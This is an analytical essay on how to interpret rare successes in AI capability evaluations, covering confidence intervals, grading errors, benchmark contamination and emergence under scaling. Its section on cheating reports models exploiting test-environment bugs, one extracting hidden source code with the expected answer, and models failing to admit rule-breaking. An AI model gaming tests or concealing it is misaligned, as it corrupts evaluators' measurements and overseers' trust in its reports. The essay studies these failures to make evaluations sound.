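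The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction in 2020 to comparisons between species and between people and machines. Identical test conditions may be unfair because they can hold back one kind of subject more than another. Harding and Sharadin extend the point to comparisons between models, and recommend testing each model under the conditions that suit it best. A model that succeeds on 1 attempt in 50 with a standard prompt may do much better with another prompt, or when it can reason step by step.

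But the distinction could excuse any failure, because a tester can always blame the conditions. It only helps if someone finds conditions in which the model succeeds reliably. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model lacks the capability if no such conditions exist, but testers can try only some conditions, so a negative verdict is always provisional. Further training can provide indirect evidence, because a model that becomes reliable after a small amount of it probably had the skill already.

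### One result, several verdicts

Organisations that test models define success in different ways. METR reports time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success. A cyber range counts as solved if a model completes it at least once. Some developers' risk frameworks require stronger safeguards when the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the next level of danger. Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. Either result counts as solving the range, but the first is below both of METR's success rates and the second is below 80 percent.

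| Standard | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at least half the time | Not met | Met |
| Succeeds at least 80 percent of the time | Not met | Not met |
| Has completed the task once | Met | Met |
| Developer cannot rule the capability out | Met | Met |
| Harding and Sharadin, if every run was a genuine try | Not met, unless the danger lowers the bar | Depends on the bar |

Ten attempts are too few to be sure whether the model meets the 50 percent standard. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would complete the range three times or fewer in ten attempts about 17 percent of the time. For a model with a true rate of 80 percent, the chance is less than 0.1 percent, so this model almost certainly falls short of the 80 percent standard.

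METR's horizons also describe a model's results over many tasks, not one. Suppose a range takes skilled people ten hours and is typical of tasks that long. If a model completes it 30 percent of the time, METR's formula, with β equal to 1, gives the model a 50 percent time horizon of about 4.3 hours and an 80 percent horizon of just over one hour. A headline that the model "solved" a ten-hour task and a report that its 80 percent horizon is about one hour could both be accurate.

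The "cannot rule out" standard is the easiest to meet, because it requires only that the developer has not shown that the model lacks the capability. Even a model that failed all ten of its attempts might meet it.

Some machine learning researchers define capability more strictly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items, so a single success or failure doesn't show whether a model has the capability. A model may fail an item because its wording is ambiguous or because the grading software misread the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), on training models with verified answers, separates tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves reliably, and sets a threshold to exclude lucky guesses. It describes the tasks in between as the frontier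 of the model's learning. This fits the claim that reliable competence soon follows rare successes, but it is part of a definition, not evidence of how soon the model will master those tasks.

### When a success cannot be a fluke

Defenders of the near-term claim can reply that nobody completes a long technical task by accident, whereas the darts player will eventually hit the bullseye after enough throws. If UNIFORM chose from 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer would be about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Once testers have ruled out leaked answers and cheating, a verified success on such a task shows that the model has the necessary skills and fails only to combine them reliably.

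This is a good reply to Kenny's example, and it explains why a success rate means little unless we know how often guessing would succeed. Kenny also said that he could not spell "seize", although he got it right half the time by guessing whether the "e" or the "i" came first. A model that completes a ten-hour programming task 2 percent of the time has shown far more skill than Kenny did by guessing.

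But a model that couldn't have completed a whole task by luck may still have guessed one essential step. Suppose a model succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts at a 30-step task. If it has the same chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it gets each one right about 88 percent of the time. This model has the capability, because it has every skill the task requires and fails only by making too many mistakes. Another model could have the same success rate because it always gets 29 of the steps right and has a 1 in 50 chance of guessing the remaining one, in which case it lacks a skill the task requires.

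These two models have very different prospects. If a later version of each could notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, the model that makes scattered mistakes would fail each step only 1.5 percent of the time and complete the whole task about 64 percent of the time. With two retries per step, it would complete the task 95 percent of the time. The model that has to guess would go from 2 to 4 percent with one retry, and to 6 percent with two. Real mistakes are not always noticeable, reversible or independent, so the first model's gains are a best case. Without retries, the first model would have to get each step right more than 99 percent of the time to reach 80 percent on the whole task, which means cutting its errors about sixteenfold.

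Testers can often tell whether a rare success came from an unreliable capability or a lucky guess by looking at where the failed runs went wrong. If the failures are spread over many steps, the model probably needs to become more reliable. If nearly all of them happen at the same step, the one success may have been a lucky guess there, and testers can check by starting new runs just before that step.

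## Telling a real rare success from luck, leaked answers and cheating

Before testers study where a model's failed runs went wrong, they have to check that the successful run was real. A run can pass because of luck, a grading mistake, a memorised answer or a breach of the test's rules. Even a real success reveals little about AI if people do just as well without it.

### How little ten attempts can establish

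A result such as 3 successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a wide range of true success rates. Statisticians express that range as a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from 0 to 31 percent, because a model with a true rate of 31 percent would still fail all ten attempts about 2.5 percent of the time.

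| Successes | Observed rate | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 to 31% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.03 to 5.4% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1 to 25% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26 to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74 to 100% |

The last three rows come from AISI's cyber ranges. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't quite establish reliable competence, since it would take 17 successes in a row to raise the lower end of the interval above 80 percent.

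Claude Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 and later 6 of 10, do not show that the model improved. If the nine successes were divided at random among the two versions' twenty attempts, Fisher's exact test gives a 37 percent chance of a split at least this uneven (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually require less than 5 percent. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a large jump takes far fewer attempts. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted Zero Energy only three times and failed each time, comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 attempts would give p ≈ 0.003.

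A tester can also inflate a success rate by choosing when to stop. Suppose someone runs a model until it first succeeds, then reports one success out of the total number of attempts. If the true rate is 5 percent, the reported rate will average about 16 percent. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that decides when to stop based on how precise or stable the estimate is.

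### Repeated attempts at the same items

These intervals apply only to a single item. To estimate a success rate for a whole kind of task, testers have to combine attempts at several items. Attempts at the same item tend to turn out alike, so the data are clustered. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, can more than triple when the calculation accounts for clustering.

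The skewed test from earlier, with its Beta(0.1, 1.9) spread of success rates, shows why. On that test, two attempts at the same item have a correlation ρ of 1 / (0.1 + 1.9 + 1), or one third. With k attempts at each item, clustering multiplies the variance of the average score by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

For ten attempts per item this factor is 4, so the standard error is twice the naive one, and ten attempts at each of ten items are as informative as one attempt at each of 25 items. For thirty attempts per item, the standard error is 3.3 times the naive one. However often a tester repeats an item, the repeats never count for more than three independent attempts. Testers still need repeats to measure how reliable a model is on a particular item, but they need more items to estimate an average over many tasks precisely.

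*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's hierarchical model, which groups attempts within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. The model estimates every level at once and pulls each group's estimate towards those of similar groups, most strongly when a group has little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

Suppose a model fails an item on the skewed test ten times. Based on those attempts alone, the interval for its success rate on that item reaches 31 percent. If we also account for how success rates vary across the test, the best estimate is 0.8 percent and the upper end falls to about 8 percent. One success in ten would raise the estimate to 9 percent.

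AISI applied its method to GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts at each task. According to *HiBayES*, AISI's summary of the work, success rates had the same U-shaped spread as in other agent tests, and the statistical model that fitted best used a Beta distribution to allow for the extra spread.

Pooling works only if the grouped items are comparable. If a dangerous task is easier for a model than the rest of its group, failures on the other tasks will make the model look safer than it is. Items can also be more alike than the groups suggest. Prompts in the same test are often not independent, so Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group them by the similarity of their text instead.

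### Guessing and grading mistakes

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25 percent on average. On a 100-question test, a model that knows 5 answers and guesses the rest averages about 29 percent, but a model that knows nothing scores at least 29 percent about one time in five. Testers would need about 850 questions to have an 80 percent chance of telling the two apart. Retries make the problem worse, because a model that only guesses has a 94 percent chance of getting each question right at least once in ten tries. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking whether the whole uncertainty interval, not just the average, lies above the chance level.

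Guessing is much less likely to succeed on open-ended tasks. In AISI's cyber tests, the model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers that it could not plausibly guess. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for which the model has to submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The chance of a lucky success on FrontierMath depends on how easy the answers are to guess.

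Low success rates are also very sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.5 percent, and the grader catches every real success but also passes 1 percent of failures. In 10,000 attempts the model succeeds 50 times and fails 9,950 times. The grader passes the 50 real successes and about 100 of the failures, so only a third of the recorded successes are real, and the reported rate is three times the true one. In general,

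share of recorded successes that are real = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the true success rate and f is the share of failures that the grader passes. With the same grader, 84 percent of recorded successes are real when p is 5 percent, and 99 percent are when p is 50 percent.

Testers could subtract the grader's errors if they knew its error rate. But if they checked the grader on 200 known failures and it passed two, its true error rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. The recorded success rate of 1.5 percent falls within that range, so the model might not have succeeded at all. A second grader with the same error rate but independent mistakes would help much more. It would reject all but about one of the 100 false successes, so about 98 percent of the remaining successes would be real.

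Many graders are language models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against the common practice of analysing their raw scores as if they were correct. AISI has developed statistical models that estimate an automatic grader's quality together with the results it grades.

A computer can check mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI uses this for a set of 68 problems called FrontierMath Erdős. A proof that passes is correct if the Lean version of the problem matches the original. Epoch AI used AI to write 18 of the 68 Lean versions and acknowledges that some may contain errors.

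### Leaked answers and broken items

A success can also be false because the model saw the answer in training. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs, and a model passes an item if its fix satisfies tests that it cannot see. The bugs and their fixes come from public code that many developers use to train models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit from February of that year, in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the items. All three could reproduce parts of the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some items. Google's model did so when given only an item's ID number.

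OpenAI also had experienced engineers examine 138 items that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each item. They found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4 percent, most often tests that required details missing from the description. Those 82 items are about 16 percent of the whole set, so a model that solved everything else would score only about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so part of the apparent plateau may have been due to the test.

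GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name that the problem did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the name from the software's release notes. A model that solved only those 31 tasks would score 6 percent on this test, enough to look like the first signs of a new skill. Success on an impossible task is strong evidence of a leak, so testers could include some impossible tasks on purpose.

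Other flaws let wrong answers pass. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the advice after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. On some, the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers judged this the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, and AI agents under human supervision in 4.1 percent. Even at the lower figure, a model could score about 4 percent without completing a single fix. Rerunning the tests would not expose the mistake, because the same incomplete fix would pass every time.

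Mathematics tests have similar problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. In June, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so the errors had mostly held scores down. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly is marked as failing, so a long run of failures on that problem is not evidence that the model can't solve it.

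Keeping a test private reduces leaks but does not rule them out. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so outsiders have reason to check its models' results more carefully. A stronger safeguard is to test models whose training data ends before any solution exists. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the training data of every model it had tested on FrontierMath Erdős ended by June, before anyone had solved any of the problems, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. A model with internet access could still find solutions that appeared later, so testers also have to control what it can look up during a run.

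### Cheating

Some models succeed by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

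| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. Each way of scoring the cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure could underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats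 on software tests*.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post, though METR said their review did not change its conclusions.

In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models tried to cheat in its cyber tests, where rules limit which systems they may attack. A language model monitor read the record of each run and flagged actions that broke the rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, though none was prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may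 have missed some cases. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and most attempts may have failed. But they are similar to the rates of rare successes, so if only a few attempts work and go unnoticed, cheating could account for an entire low score. If one in ten of GPT-5.4's cheating attempts had worked unnoticed, it would have recorded successes on 1.4 percent of runs without solving any task as intended.

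AISI found that asking the models did not reliably expose cheating. The models often failed to admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results, but it doubts that its present methods will keep working as models improve.

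### How people do without the AI

When people use an AI model to complete a task, a low success rate may have nothing to do with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had only the internet.

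Four of 77 people with AI, or 5.2 percent, completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did 5 of 76 people without AI, or 6.6 percent. The four successes with AI therefore don't show that AI had begun to let novices do this work. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62 times, so AI could have greatly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. A trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate.

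AI may have helped participants make partial progress. Those with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Any benefit from mid-2025 models was probably modest, and later models may help more.

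### Checks for a claimed rare success

A claimed rare success is worth using in a forecast only if it passes these checks:

- The model succeeds again on the same item in fresh attempts, with the number set in advance. If the true rate is 5 percent, 60 fresh attempts have a 95 percent chance of including at least one success.
- Its success rate is clearly above what guessing would produce, taking any retries into account.
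- A second grader, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, also passes the result.
- An expert confirms that the item is solvable as written, and that its tests accept different correct solutions and reject incomplete ones.
- The solution was not public before the model's training data ended, or the model still succeeds after testers change details that alter the answer.
- Someone has read the full record of the successful run and found that the model stayed within the rules.
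- People or weaker models with the same tools and time, but without the model, succeed less often.

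## Experiments on models of increasing size: sudden jumps or smooth growth

After a rare success passes these checks, a forecaster still needs to know how success rates grow. The most controlled evidence comes from families of models that one developer trained in nearly the same way at different sizes. If success on a task rises gradually with size, a low success rate comes before a high one. If it jumps, a model can score zero shortly before a successor becomes reliable, and nobody will see a rare success in between.

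### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which models seemed to gain an ability suddenly as they grew, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted it. They measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and by parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

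In a typical case, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much training compute. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, whereas models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

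Some techniques for improving a model's performance followed the same pattern. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Further training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. A tester who tried either technique on a small model could have wrongly concluded that it doesn't work.

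A model's failure on a test can wrongly suggest an obstacle that more training compute cannot remove. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context. Its developers suspected its basic design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

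Wei and colleagues also examined the probability that models gave to the right answers on six of the emergent tasks. This probability was already improving at model sizes where the scores had not changed. The improvement did not help them predict the size at which the scores would rise, but it suggested that the scores might not have reflected earlier progress.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

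Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option its highest probability. A smooth metric gives partial credit.

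For exact match, the mechanism is simple. If an answer is L tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact-match score = pᴸ

With ten tokens, steady progress on each token produces a long period near zero and then a steep rise.

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Chance of getting all ten right |
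|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 74% | 2.6 | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

A model that goes from the first row to the third nearly halves its mistakes, but on a small test its score hardly changes.

Training lowers a model's loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one. When developers make models larger, loss usually falls smoothly along a power law. In terms of loss,

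exact-match score = e^(−L × loss per token)

Suppose that each model generation halves the loss, and that today's model scores 5 percent. The previous model would have succeeded once in 400 attempts, and the one before it once in 160,000. The next four would score 22, 47, 69 and 83 percent. On a test of 100 questions, the previous model would have had a 78 percent chance of scoring zero, even though its successor scores 5 percent. Testers need far more attempts, or resampling methods built for tiny rates, to detect a success rate that low.

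This is Ord's constant failure rate with tokens in place of minutes, so the climb from 5 to 80 percent again takes 3.7 steps. Here each step halves the loss, so the loss must become 13.4 times lower. If loss is inversely proportional to the square root of model size, that takes a model about 180 times larger, so smooth growth need not be fast.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to emerge suddenly as the models grew. The researchers then counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the same answers. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

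They also generated more test questions and found that every model scored above chance, even on exact match. Some of the apparent zeros were therefore low success rates that the original tests were too small to detect. This supports the assumption behind the near-term claim, that rare success is a stage on the way to competence. It also weakens the all-clear, since testers had missed that stage.

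LaMDA's apparent jumps on multiple-choice tasks also disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues then produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

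The paper does not claim that real jumps never happen. Its formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. The paper acknowledges that this is false, though the formula still reproduced the overall pattern. The GPT-3 family also leaves a large gap in model size, because its biggest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a smooth line through four points cannot exclude a sudden change within that gap.

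### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Compounding mistakes over long answers cannot explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that many of the emergent tasks were classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. For these, the explanation has to be that the choice is scored all-or-nothing.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which results on BIG-Bench counted as emergent. Their statistic for this divides the total rise in score by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the total rise is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is below their threshold for emergence, but a safety team would want to know about a jump from 20 to 90 percent between one model and the next.

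Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence for real thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared the models by pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the text it first learns from, instead of by size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

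On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then performance climbed gradually. None of the 28 smaller models trained on up to 500 billion tokens rose above guessing on those four sets, although they were improving on the other eight.

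Du and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the two sets of exam questions with two smooth metrics, the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The threshold remained with both. They could not do the same for the word problems, where the models answered in free text and were scored by exact match.

These results suggest that a low score can be a better sign of coming improvement than a zero. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually, so a model that did slightly better than guessing was at the start of that rise. Before the threshold, scores alone did not show whether a model was close to crossing it. The loss did show this, but only because Du and colleagues had already found the threshold with other models trained on the same text. Losses on different training texts are not directly comparable, and the researchers warned that larger models may not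 reveal any new thresholds.

Partial credit can also mislead someone who does not know beforehand which kind of credit tracks the final result. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the Brier score improved even before the threshold, although the models were still no better than a guesser who gave every option the same probability. Counting correct digits is a natural way to give partial credit in arithmetic. A tester could likewise count the completed steps of a cyberattack, but a model that lacks one essential skill may complete all the other steps every time and never finish. Testers often can't tell which smooth metric is suitable until some model has succeeded.

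### Why single scores remained hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) calculated how closely models' results on each question followed their training compute. They used five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

On a set of science questions, about 90 percent of items had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the logarithm of the model's probability for the right answer. Only 40 percent of items passed the same bar when that probability was measured as a share of the total for all the listed options. The correlations were weaker still for accuracy. The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, even though it is a smooth metric.

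Accuracy was hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest evenly among three wrong ones, it picks the right answer. If it gives one wrong option 0.5, it picks that one instead. Larger models generally gave more probability to the right options, but they often gave more to the wrong ones as well, by amounts that varied over many orders of magnitude. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would have to predict how the probability of every wrong option on every question will change. The study covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, and its findings may not carry over to free-form tasks, which have no fixed list of wrong options. But it shows that the probability of the right answer can rise smoothly without accuracy doing the same.

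The 2022 post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* is a cruder test of the natural forecasting strategy of assuming that recent gains will continue. PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The post compared each BIG-Bench task's gain between the small and medium models with its gain between the medium and large ones. The R² was 0.04, so the earlier gain accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in the later one. Results for the Gopher and Chinchilla model families were similar.

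Part of this would be expected even if progress were steady. In the earlier example of equal steps in log-odds, the gains were 4, 17, 37, 29 and 9 points, so a small gain came before a larger one early on and a large gain came before a smaller one later. But the correlation was still zero when the post's author converted the Gopher scores to log-odds.

Commenters objected that many of the tasks had only about 100 questions, and that two gains from one family of models give only one comparison, however many tasks it covers. One also thought that the PaLM results looked positively correlated in log-odds. The author replied that noise alone would produce a negative correlation. If the medium model scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. The smallest Gopher models showed this negative pattern. A correlation near zero could therefore result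 from noise cancelling out a real positive trend.

The analysis tests whether gains persist, but the near-term claim requires only that a task with a low but real success rate will soon have a high one. Still, the result should lower confidence in forecasts that estimate a task's growth rate from two successive scores, such as the earlier calculation from 1 and 5 percent. Averages across tasks may be easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found clearer trends in dozens of benchmarks combined than in single tasks.

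### Skills that appear at random points in training

All of these comparisons treat each model size as having one fixed level of ability. But training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and two models that differ only in their seeds can end up with different skills.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using the Pythia family of models, which Brown and colleagues had used in their tests of repeated attempts. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Researchers had saved copies of each model throughout its training, so Baherwani and colleagues could find when a skill first appeared. In one task, the model saw a sequence, then the same sequence without its last item, and had to supply that item.

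At the smaller sizes, some seeds produced models that never learned this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds produced models that did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied randomly from seed to seed. The probability that a model gave to the right token stayed very small, then rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next, so the jump was not a result of all-or-nothing scoring. For most of the training, those copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

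Baherwani and colleagues cite a similar result by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size usually either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on the seed. A 30 percent success rate across ten seeds could therefore mean that three models always succeed and seven never do. A developer that trains only one flagship model would see either reliable success or complete failure, with no stage of rare success.

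The skill depended on attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Attention is divided among many heads, each of which can select different tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first saved copy that had the skill and inserted them into the copy just before it. This closed most of the gap between the two copies, so the earlier one had lacked little besides those patterns. They saw something similar in models they trained on artificial puzzles. When the puzzles were long, a model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned almost immediately if they directed its attention to the relevant places.

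A model that scores zero on a task may therefore lack only one piece of what the task requires. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in small models, based on continuous measures of their internal workings. Researchers have fine-tuned small models to look for hidden skills and see which abilities larger models will have.

Sudden changes in single skills are compatible with smooth overall progress. Baherwani and colleagues found that, even within one task, a model learned different examples at different times, so its score on a test with hundreds of such examples would rise gradually. Their results also fit the idea that the smooth fall in pre-training loss is the sum of many small jumps. Such jumps would help explain why agents in recent tests solve many tasks every time and fail many others every time, while average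 scores move slowly.

GPT-3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and the tasks are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger models acquire more sophisticated skills in the same way.

### A blind forecast on ten new seeds

If skills appear suddenly, warning signs inside the model would be useful. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when models develop induction heads, which let them continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. The formula uses only the batch size (the number of text samples per training step) and the length of each sample. Doubling the batch size cuts the training steps needed by 28 percent, and doubling the length cuts them by a third. The formula fitted well, with an R² of 0.968, but it predicts the same moment for training runs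 that differ only in their random seed.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between seeds. He trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, they learned to continue repeated patterns. Before that, each model developed an attention head that looks at the previous token, a known building block of induction. The head appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill, or about 15 percent of training. Models that developed the head earlier also tended to acquire the skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The fall in training loss ranked the models equally well, but came only about 50 steps before the skill.

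Before training the next models, Howe set a rule predicting that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the early head's score reached 0.10. He tested the rule on ten new seeds with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and the skill appeared within the predicted window in all ten. With a new artificial language, it did so in nine of ten. Neither test produced a false alarm among three control models that could not learn the skill. However, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 69 percent, and Howe recorded his plans in his own public repository rather than with a third party.

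Further experiments exposed two weaknesses in the rule:

- When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, the gap between warning and skill grew 2.27-fold. He replaced the fixed window with a proportional one, in which the skill appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. This held for five of five new models.
- In a language where the early head was useful for another reason, the warning went off in all ten models that could not learn the skill. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of the skill in the model's behaviour.

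The models' behaviour began to improve slightly before the jump. In the 30 original models, the timing of this early improvement had almost no relation to when the skill arrived (rank correlation −0.03), which is the most relevant result for rare successes. Partial success was a sign that the models were changing, but only the internal signal predicted when the skill would arrive.

Howe ran all of these experiments on one consumer graphics card. He also checked seven public sets of models from three families, and found that the early head appeared before the skill in each family. One small Pythia model acquired the induction skill but later lost much of it. Howe does not claim that the method works for the most advanced models. Researchers know the building blocks of induction, but not those of most dangerous abilities. Developers of large models also train one model at a time, without multiple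 seeds or control models to calibrate a warning.

### From controlled scaling to new releases

In these experiments, a low success rate was most informative when failures came from many small mistakes, as in arithmetic. The rate then reflects a quantity that falls smoothly, and a forecaster can estimate how far it still has to fall. A verified success rate above the level of guessing is also a sign that a model has passed any threshold like the one that Du and colleagues found. A model with no successes could be one generation short of a visible success, lack a single attention pattern, or be nowhere near able to do the task. The experiments therefore give good support to the claim that rare successes eventually lead to reliable competence, and strong reason not to treat a lack of successes as an all-clear. They give weaker support to the claim that reliable competence will follow soon, because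 they measure growth against model size or training steps rather than months or releases.

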